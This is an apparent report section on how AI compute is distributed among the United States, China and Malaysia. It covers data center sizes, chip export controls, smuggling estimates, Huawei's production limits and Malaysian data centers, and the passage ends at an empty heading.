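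Much of the money goes to chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Chips have been scarce throughout this period, which has favored customers who can place very large orders early. IFP, a Washington think tank, cites a report that Nvidia moved production capacity from its older H200 chip to its new Vera Rubin series because of strong American demand. Even so, American cloud companies told investors that a lack of compute was limiting their sales.

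Google and Amazon also design their own chips, so they depend less on Nvidia. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped enough of them in the third quarter of 2026 to match the computing power of about 2 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is equal to about a tenth of all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

The leading AI developers are among the cloud companies' largest customers. OpenAI used data centers with a total capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It rents most of this capacity from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on compute in 2025, and OpenAI's president testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic's spending was set to double in one quarter, from about $3 billion to $6 billion. It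 could afford this because its annualized revenue had just risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months.

The American lead rests on older internet businesses as well as these developers, and those businesses would have bought many AI chips even without ChatGPT. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute. Adding xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta probably still leaves the total below half. Much of the rest is used for more routine work. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that Meta used about half of its AI compute to choose which posts and advertisements to show people.

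All of this explains why American companies own so many chips, but those companies could have put them in other countries. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy find that projects start operating sooner in the United States than in most other places, and they consider this speed more important to a project's returns than cheap electricity or tax breaks.

### New Carlisle and Colossus 2

This spending paid for the two largest American sites, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Memphis, Tennessee. Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle, and Anthropic uses them. The Memphis site, Colossus 2, belongs to SpaceX, which now includes xAI.

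| | New Carlisle | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Power for computing equipment | 1,037 MW | 946 MW |
| Compute | 818,000 H100e | about 1.1–1.2 million H100e |
| Compute per megawatt | about 790 H100e | about 1,200 H100e |

The power figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated in November. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The compute figure for New Carlisle is an October estimate from Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. The figure for Colossus 2 follows from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which puts Huawei's site in China at 81,000 H100e, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

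New Carlisle has more power than Colossus 2 but less compute, because its Amazon Trainium2 chips perform fewer operations per watt than the newer Nvidia chips in Colossus 2. Which site is the world's largest therefore depends on whether size is measured by power or by compute.

New Carlisle and Colossus 2 have both grown quickly. New Carlisle had about 500,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to reach about 1.75 million in early 2028. Its capital cost would then be $72.9 billion, up from $39.3 billion in October 2026. Colossus 2 grew faster. It and the older Colossus 1 together had about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Colossus 1 accounts for roughly 300,000 of these, so Colossus 2 would have had about 250,000, less than a quarter of its capacity in November 2026.

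A US developer that runs short of compute can sometimes rent it from a domestic competitor. Anthropic now rents all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, although xAI built them to train its own models.

Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, held it with 80,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The record holders since then include Colossus 1, New Carlisle, Microsoft's Fairwater in Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus, all in the United States.

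New Carlisle alone appears to have more computing power than every major publicly reported AI data center in Europe combined, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. Europe as a whole may still have more, because much of the world's compute is in smaller or unreported sites. Even in the United States, the largest sites hold a minority of the compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put 13 large American sites at about 2.5 million H100e, or around 15% of the world total. If the country had three-quarters of that total, these sites held only about a fifth of American compute. But the size of the largest sites matters a great deal for training a frontier model, and the American advantage over Europe in such sites is enormous.

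### Power, permits and money

Pilz and colleagues expected electricity to become the main limit on growth. Extrapolating from 2019–2025, they projected that the largest AI supercomputer would need about 1 gigawatt in June 2027. New Carlisle's computing equipment alone had reached that level by October 2026. Cooling and other overhead add another 20–50% at the sites Epoch AI tracks. So far, American companies have found power faster than the forecast assumed, partly by building many new sites near major power infrastructure in the Midwest and South.

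If the same trend continues, a single system would need 9 gigawatts in 2030, about as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. No known industrial facility uses close to that much. Companies can split a training run among several sites, as Google reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. This makes it easier to find enough power at each site, but the country still has to generate the same total.

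Utilities also have trouble predicting how much power they will need. GlobeSt describes "phantom data centers", whose developers request electricity without firm plans to build. A utility that plans for every request may prepare for demand that never comes, or delay projects that are ready to build because others are ahead of them in the queue.

Local governments can stop a project even when there is enough power. In Wilmington, Ohio, the planning commission postponed a decision on an Amazon data center because of "unanswered questions". Opposition has also reached national politics. In the 2026 midterm elections, candidates of both parties campaigned on electricity bills that they blamed on data centers, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale (2026).

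If one town rejects a project, the developer may build it in the next county or another state, which leaves the US share unchanged. If opposition became common enough to delay construction across the country, companies would have a reason to build abroad, and the US share would fall. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn that grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are becoming tighter constraints.

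Money became a more serious concern in late 2026. 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* that an index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. In *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, Reuters (2026) attributed the sharp fall in tech stocks on November 5 to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow data center construction.

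A fall in share prices doesn't stop construction by itself, but American companies are less able to absorb one than they were a few years ago. According to Epoch AI, the largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and it now takes up most of their operating profits. They can't keep up that pace for long without outside money or much higher revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic also rely partly on investors to pay their cloud bills, so a loss of investor confidence would also hurt the cloud companies through these customers.

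The effect on the US share is less clear, since a slump would slow construction in many countries. The share would fall only if American companies cut back more than others, which is plausible because governments in China and the Gulf can keep funding projects after private investors stop.

### Reliance on Taiwan

Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, whichever company designs them. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025) reports that Taiwan had 92% of the world's manufacturing capacity for the most complex logic chips, which do the calculations in AI systems. The United States had none in 2022. The Taiwanese company TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but companies still package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. According to a forum post on SemiWiki, production often costs over 25% more in the United States than in Taiwan, which helps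 to explain why $50 billion in federal subsidies and the threat of tariffs have moved so little of the industry.

A war or blockade could therefore cut the United States off from most new AI chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* describes a conflict in the Taiwan Strait as a threat to the future of the American AI industry. According to SemiWiki, a confidential 2022 study for the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that losing Taiwan's chips could also cut US economic output by 11% and China's by even more.

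In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Daniel Carey, who wrote the analysis, used input-output tables to trace chips and to model a shock to Taiwan and a decoupling, or breakup of trade.

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry. A chip might go from a factory in Taiwan to a circuit-board maker in China, then into a car that a delivery company buys. Someone who counted only chip imports would miss the car factory and the delivery company. An analyst can use the table to follow the chips through each purchase and add up the economic activity that depends on them.

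The 2.7 is a ratio, so it doesn't indicate how large the losses would be. They could be 2.7% in China and 1% in the United States, for example, or 27% and 10%. Such tables also usually describe past purchases, so they can miss how firms would adapt by using up stocks, redesigning products or finding other suppliers.

The estimate also doesn't mean that American AI is less exposed to a chip shortage than Chinese AI, because an economy that makes a lot of electronics can be very exposed even if it has few AI data centers. The United States may have more to lose in AI chips, because it buys far more of them and China makes some of its own. Losing Taiwan's supply would drastically slow the growth of American AI compute, but chips already in American data centers would keep working. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and at that rate China would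 need many years to catch up with what the United States has already installed.

A breakup of trade would also create problems for US chipmakers. China supplies more than 5% of their equipment and materials and has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Building more factories in the United States reduces dependence on Taiwan but can increase the need for these materials.

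### The US share to 2030

Forecasts of the American lead usually give a direction but no percentage. In 2025 Pilz and colleagues concluded the United States would probably stay ahead for at least another six years. They assumed it would continue to lead in cloud computing and AI development, control key parts of the chip supply chain, and have a government willing to use that control. One of the policies they cited, limits on chip exports to countries that are not close allies, ended within months. The other assumptions still hold. IFP also expects the US share to stay near 75%, because companies are still building the world's largest clusters there.

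Lists of planned sites can't supply the missing percentage. Federal Reserve staff charted planned AI clusters through 2030 but left out China because little information about its projects is available. A US share calculated from that total would be too high.

Suppose that the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026, which is its share of the compute acquired since 2022, and that nobody retires any chips. If the world total keeps doubling every nine months, it will be about 40 times as large by the end of 2030, and the chips that existed at the end of 2026 will make up only 2.5% of it. Annual spending is already near $1 trillion, so growth that fast may be unrealistic. The last column of the table therefore assumes a doubling every 18 months.

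| Share of new compute going to the US, 2027–2030 | US share in 2030, doubling every 9 months | US share in 2030, doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 78%, as in early 2026 | 78% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 62% |
| 50% | 51% | 53% |

The existing lead offers little protection in either case, because new chips soon outnumber old ones. But the United States would keep more than half of the world's compute even if its share of new chips fell from 78% to 50% for four years. Its share would have to fall below 50% for it to lose its majority by 2030, which would take both serious delays at home and very fast construction elsewhere.

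## China: AI chips and data centers under export controls

China acquired nearly all of its AI chips after October 2022, when the United States began restricting which chips China could buy. By early 2026, the chips inside China had computing power equivalent to about 1.8–2 million Nvidia H100s. Roughly half of that computing power came from Chinese-designed chips, often containing foreign parts, and the rest came from chips that were legally imported or smuggled.

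### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

Under the rules of October 2022, exporters needed a license to send certain advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025) notes that the rules also limited how far Americans could help Chinese factories produce certain chips.

The export controls based license requirements on a chip's arithmetic speed and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its A100 and H100 but had slower links to other chips. Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s, according to ChinaTalk, before the US government restricted both chips in October 2023.

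The new rules were much stricter on arithmetic speed, so Nvidia designed the H20. It has only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed, but its memory is so fast that it is arguably better than an H100 at inference. Chinese buyers bought about 1.5 million. The US government began requiring a license for the H20 in April 2025 and agreed in July to let sales resume. GPS Daily's *The US-China chip war in dates* reports that Beijing then barred Chinese companies from buying it, to push them toward domestic chips. A separate US rule of December 2024 had already cut off exports to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that supplies an AI chip with data.

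On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, which is nearly seven times as fast as the H20 at arithmetic. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026. A presidential proclamation put a 25% tariff on such chips if they enter the United States on their way to a foreign customer, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

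Few H200s reached China at first. In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that exports so far were "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August Beijing approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's US license reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each. Nvidia then announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping. It had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25 (The Express Tribune, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

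AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two unnamed people who say about 600,000 more H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing would not approve large imports. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At $25,000 each, roughly the manufacturer's price of an H100, they would cost $15 billion. Sellers may still own some of them, or the figure may be too high. If the figure is right, Beijing is keeping out about two-thirds as much compute as Huawei will produce in 2026.

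In November the US government also extended its license requirements to some of the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. In early December Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defense bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

### Where China's chips came from

In April 2026 ChinaTalk added up the chips that had reached China or been made there:

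| Source | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Total in China | about 1.8 million | – |

ChinaTalk counts roughly another million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad. The table predates the H200 deliveries.

More than 80% of the legally imported compute came from the A800, H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules then in force. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 H100e, more than three-quarters of the compute from Chinese-designed chips. Alibaba's chip unit is next with about 70,000, followed by Cambricon with 44,000.

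Much of the computing power counted as domestic comes from chips with foreign parts. Huawei's Ascend 910C provides about 500,000 of the 904,000 H100e, and Epoch AI cites a teardown that found it contains processor dies from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea. In 2024 Huawei got around the controls by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company. Chinese firms also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the ban on memory took effect.

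The smuggling estimate is the most uncertain in the table. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate than ChinaTalk, with a median of 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. With that median, China's total would be about 2 million H100e, a third of it smuggled.

Epoch AI made two separate estimates of chip smuggling into China, one based on chips diverted from legitimate supply chains outside the country and the other on sales to buyers inside it. For the first, it collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The 12 cases add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents, and two of them make up almost 90% of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. In the other, reporters found that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported tens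 of thousands more chips than Nvidia could find in Megaspeed's data centers.

Epoch AI reduces the total because some of these allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then raises the total to account for undiscovered smuggling. Its central assumption is that investigators have detected about 25% of the diverted compute, but it considers values from 10% to 80%. The median estimate across thousands of random combinations of such assumptions is about 530,000 H100e.

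Epoch AI's second method multiplies the number of gray-market vendors in China by the number of chips each sells. Reporters' accounts suggest there were 38–150 vendors in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. With an allowance for buyers who bypass the vendors, this method gives about 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI puts more weight on the first method, but the combined median is closer to the second method's estimate. This is because both sets of results include a few very high values, which raise the median when the two are averaged.

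Some of the same chips probably appear in both methods, so the agreement between them is weaker support than it looks. ChinaTalk's figure isn't a fully independent check either, because it builds on a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, whose model Epoch AI also adapted for the resale side. A single new case can change such estimates a lot. News of the Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. The evidence that smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of H100e is good, but it doesn't support any exact total.

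### Why Huawei cannot simply make more chips

Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will make nearly twice as many AI chips in 2026 as in 2025, but that the 2026 chips will provide only 880,000 H100 equivalents, or 3.8% of Nvidia's 23 million. The figure is 6% at the end of Epoch AI's range most favorable to Huawei.

CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That looks exaggerated, because a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100 equivalents, close to what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

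Huawei's first problem is manufacturing. Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, and the smallest patterns require extreme ultraviolet machines, which China can't buy. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, uses older machines and builds up each fine pattern from several coarser exposures. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how SMIC used this method to make the 7-nanometer processor in a 2023 Huawei phone, which was well beyond what the controls were meant to allow. But the extra exposures are slow and expensive, and they can shrink the patterns only so far. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030.

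Huawei could make up for lower density with larger chips, but these are more likely to contain a defect. If defects occur at random with density D, the share of dies (the separate pieces of silicon) with area A that have no defect is

yield = e^(−D × A)

In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone-sized dies of 137 mm² work, but only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work with the same density of defects. For its 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, Huawei cut each processor die from about 665 mm² to 400 mm². At that defect density, this would raise the yield from 18% to 35%. Since more small dies also fit on a wafer, Huawei would get over three times as many good dies per wafer. The actual yields are unknown. The tradeoff is lower performance, as the 950 has about a third less rated compute than its predecessor, the 910C.

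Memory is the tighter limit for now. Epoch AI reconstructs Huawei's 2026 output of 1.5 million chips from the memory available for them:

- 750,000 use slower memory that isn't HBM
- 430,000 use HBM that Huawei stockpiled or that smugglers brought in during 2025
- 240,000 use Chinese HBM
- 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM

Only 16% of the chips therefore have Chinese HBM. Huawei sells the version with slower memory mainly for the first stage of inference, in which a model reads the user's request. That stage needs a lot of arithmetic but moves less data than writing the answer. This is a sensible use of what Huawei has, but the chips are less useful for other work.

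Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make only about one two-hundredth as much compute as Nvidia that year, because Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte. By 2028, Chinese memory makers should have narrowed the gap in HBM to a factor of 11, but Nvidia's better chips would widen the gap in compute per gigabyte to a factor of 9. Huawei would still make only about one-hundredth as much compute as Nvidia, and more memory alone would not close the gap.

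Software problems make the performance gap between Chinese and Western chips larger in practice than their rated specifications suggest. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on site, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

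### The case for Huawei

The more optimistic view of China's prospects is based on comparing whole systems instead of single chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384 chips so tightly that they work almost like one machine. At 0.76 H100e per chip, it has about 290 H100e, compared with 180 for a 72-chip rack of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, but it takes up 16 racks. Huawei planned to ship systems of 8,192 chips in late 2026.

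Every chip in Nvidia's rack can communicate with every other at full speed. Huawei can't do this with thousands of chips, so its largest system connects neighboring chips with fast links and distant chips with slower, shared ones. Performance depends on how well software keeps related work on nearby chips, and Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well this works. A commenter in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, judged Huawei's smaller system about half as cost-efficient as what American companies can buy. Better links let one job use more of China's chips but don't increase the number it has.

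China's lead in electricity is well supported, but its effect on AI is less certain. *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025 and plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of capacity by 2030. OpenAI has warned that this "electron gap" threatens the American lead. But China has far more power than its AI chips can use. All of Huawei's 2026 chips together would need less than 2 gigawatts if they are about as efficient as those at its Horinger site. The electricity advantage would matter if American companies ran short of power while Chinese chip production grew quickly, and a LessWrong commenter thinks this could let China overtake the United States after 2030.

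How many AI chips Huawei can make depends heavily on memory. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, used about 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025, and analysts expect 100,000 a month in 2028. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic scenario, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12–18 million Nvidia H100s in 2030, 14 to 20 times its 2026 output. Nvidia would still be far ahead, since Epoch AI expects it to make the equivalent of nearly 100 million in 2028. But even the low end of Huawei's range is more than half of all the AI compute that existed in the world at the end of 2025.

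In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits, which would raise density without better printing machines. It has started with phone chips, which are smaller and run cooler, and expects its first stacked Ascend chip in 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack denser layers in 2028.

### Horinger: from cooling units to chips

Production estimates don't show how much of this compute is in any one place. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the campus's compute from satellite images and public records.

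The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The northern buildings have few or no cooling towers, so they are unlikely to hold many AI chips, which produce far more heat than ordinary servers. Four buildings in the other two zones have dense rows of cooling equipment. Cottier and Bye used the type, size and number of these units to estimate a capacity of 286 megawatts for computing equipment.

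Cottier and Bye then checked which buildings were running. One image shows what looks like water vapor above a cooling tower. Others show colored ghost images around the fans, which appear because the blades move between the moments when a satellite records different colors. Three of the four buildings showed such signs. The fourth had not opened by September 2026, and they expected it to open by December.

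To account for unused racks, Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the area. This reduces the total for the four buildings from 286 megawatts to about 216, of which the three open buildings account for 170.

Because the images can't show which chips are inside, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened. This gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. At 0.76 H100e per 910C and about a third of an H100e per 910B, these rounded counts come to about 82,000 H100e, close to the published median of 81,000 (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000).

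The interval is wide because estimating the number of chips from cooling fans takes many steps. The result is still plausible, since it would mean that Horinger has about 11% of all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger would have only about 12% of the compute at Colossus 2 in the United States, compared with 7% at the median.

Cottier and Bye looked for larger Chinese sites and found only two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. They could have missed some, but no known Chinese site comes close to the American leaders. Horinger reached 81,000 H100e in August 2026, which was about the world record two years earlier. Epoch AI expects a fifth building to raise Horinger's total to 141,000 in early 2028, when New Carlisle should have about 12 times as much.

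Horinger also uses power less efficiently, getting about 480 H100e from each megawatt compared with about 1,200 at Colossus 2. China can supply the extra electricity, but each unit of compute also requires more chips, buildings and cooling.

### How Chinese developers stay competitive

China's best models are only months behind the American ones, although its data centers are two years behind. One reason is efficient design. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many specialized parts and use only a few for each piece of text. A model that uses 5% of its parameters at a time needs roughly a twentieth of the arithmetic of a model of the same size that uses all of them. The full model still has to fit in memory, which is one reason large systems of linked chips suit Chinese developers.

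The chip shortage also gives developers a reason to do engineering work that a better-supplied company might skip. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that industry constraints and government policy have pushed Chinese developers toward other kinds of progress. But American developers can copy published efficiency methods and apply them to more chips, so an efficiency advantage may not last long.

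Developers can also concentrate their chips on a few important jobs. A country with 2 million H100e needs only 5% of them for a training run on 100,000. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* concludes that China has enough GPUs to match leading American runs of about that size, and possibly runs several times larger, despite a large overall deficit. In practice, the chips are harder to gather in one place because they belong to many companies and are of different types. Concentrating them would no longer be enough if a single frontier model requires millions of GPUs by 2030, as CSIS expects if current trends continue.

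Chinese officials have encouraged a similar division of labor, telling AI labs to use domestic chips for inference while they considered allowing H200s for advanced research, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*. Domestic chips are also becoming usable for training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines, among other claims, the delivery company Meituan's report that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese AI chips. DeepSeek's failed attempt therefore doesn't show that Chinese hardware will remain inadequate.

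Another shortcut is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This takes much less compute than discovering good answers through trial and error. It works best for catching up, because it requires a stronger model to learn from.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The technique is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation as standard practice in talks that July. An unnamed US official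 told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The second view is more convincing. Distillation can help explain why Chinese models answer well, but their low running costs come from their design. Nobody has published a comparison of the same Chinese model trained with and without outputs from American models, so the size of distillation's effect is unknown.

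### What the controls have achieved

IFP estimated around December 2026 that the top five US developers have about ten times the compute of their Chinese counterparts. Comparisons of the two countries give similar ratios. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts the US advantage at nine to one, and Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts it at roughly seven to one, the same ratio as in Epoch AI's import data.

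The ratio between developers better indicates who can do frontier research. The five American developers that Epoch AI tracks used about 6 million H100e at the end of 2025. If the same ratio held then, five Chinese counterparts would have had about 600,000 in total, less than OpenAI alone was using for research, training experiments and inference. They could still have trained a strong model, but they would have had to run fewer experiments or serve fewer users.

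Export controls and lower spending both contribute to this gap. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Without the controls, Chinese developers would have bought many more chips than they did, though probably still fewer than their American rivals. CFR calculates that 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more compute than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

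The controls seem to have worked best on chipmaking machines. Without the most advanced ones, SMIC can't match TSMC's transistor density, which weakens every Ascend chip it makes. The ban on memory came too late to stop Huawei from building a stockpile, but it will matter more once the stockpile runs out. The controls on finished chips have been the easiest to get around. Nvidia twice redesigned its products to fit the rules, and smugglers may have supplied a third of the compute in China.

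Chinese models remain close behind American ones despite the controls, which have given Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei. Nvidia's Jensen Huang warned in 2025 that American restrictions and Beijing's own policies would together strengthen China's chip industry. By late 2026, Beijing was turning away H200 chips that Washington had approved, apparently accepting a shortage of compute in the meantime to develop that industry.

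The next two years should be a better test of how much this shortage matters, because Huawei will have to rely on Chinese memory and any it can smuggle while American developers add compute quickly. If compute is as decisive as supporters of the controls believe, Chinese models should fall further behind. If the lag stays at several months, the controls will mainly have limited how many people and companies in China can use advanced AI and how much research its developers can do, rather than the quality of its best models.

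## Malaysia: foreign-owned data centers and Chinese customers

Malaysia supplies land and electricity for AI chips that often belong to foreign companies and serve customers abroad. For example, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese internet company Alibaba at a site in Johor, the state next to Singapore. The building belongs to YTL, a Malaysian company. Speedmatrix is a subsidiary of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China, and the group apparently owned the chips in Johor.

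### Why data centers went to Johor

American and Chinese technology companies came to Southeast Asia for land, electricity and a foothold in its fast-growing digital markets, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026). Johor also benefits from being near Singapore, a regional hub for finance and undersea cables. Singapore has little spare land, and its government stopped approving new data centers between 2019 and 2022. Light takes about a quarter of a millisecond to travel 50 kilometers through optical fiber, so a company in Singapore can use servers in Johor with almost no added delay.

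Chinese companies had a further reason to go to Malaysia, because Nvidia could ship chips there that it couldn't ship to China. Taiwan, where most AI servers or their chips come from, exported $3.4 million of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2023. Tom's Hardware reports that the figure was $402 million a year later and $1.87 billion in March 2025. If the March 2025 exports were all AI servers at the average price Megaspeed paid, about $34,000 per GPU, they would have contained about 55,000 GPUs. That month may have been unusual, though, because buyers were hurrying to get chips before a planned US rule took effect.

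### What is operating and what Malaysia gains

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, said in November 2026 that the country had 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of 23,500 megawatts (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). That is about three-quarters of the power capacity of all the data centers in China. But only 55 were operating, Tan reports, and the rest were approved projects. Many of the centers also run ordinary online services, so these figures don't measure AI compute.

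The 23,500 megawatts may be too high even as a forecast. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators in the region may have contracted for large amounts of electricity before they had customers, with half of the capacity reserved for Chinese clients. They wanted to lock in the price, and the potential profit could exceed the penalty for not using the power.

The investment is very large for Malaysia's economy. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts it at nearly $100 billion since 2021. In the first nine months of 2026, the government approved 86 data-center and cloud projects worth 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion), or 35.2% of all approved investment.

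These totals overstate the gain to Malaysians, because much of the money pays for imported servers. Malaysia keeps the wages of construction workers, payments for land and electricity, and tax on the operators' profits, minus any tax breaks. Most of the jobs are temporary, because building a data center takes far more workers than running one.

In return, Malaysia has to provide power and water. A 100-megawatt data center cooled entirely by evaporation would use roughly 3,500 cubic meters of water a day, more than an Olympic swimming pool holds. Other cooling systems use less water but usually more electricity. The Straits Times has also reported on new pylons, noise and worries about property in Johor. If utilities build for the full 23,500 megawatts and much of the demand never appears, households and other businesses could have to pay for part of the unused equipment.

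Hosting chips hasn't made Malaysia a leading developer of models. Microsoft found that seven countries developed the world's top 200 models in 2025, and Malaysia wasn't one of them. A Malaysian developer would still have to match what foreign customers pay to rent the chips in Johor, and would need experienced researchers to use them.

### How a Chinese company uses chips in Malaysia

A Chinese developer that rents chips in Johor sends its code and training data there, trains the model and copies it back to China. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training data can take up much more space. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data and planned to take the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized by Fortune (2025).

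For years, US law generally allowed this, because export controls covered the movement of hardware, software and technical information but not the sale of computing time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of the controls, adopted this position in a 2009 advisory opinion and confirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley.

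According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, exporters have needed a license since November 2023 to send advanced chips to any company whose head office or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips are for a site in another country. Alibaba would therefore have needed US approval to buy Nvidia's best chips for its own data center in Johor, but it could rent the same chips from a Singaporean company without approval.

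Some rentals were still illegal, such as those to companies on sanctions lists. Past rentals may also lead to disputes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of BIS's new statements about the rentals' legal status "contestable".

### How much compute China uses abroad

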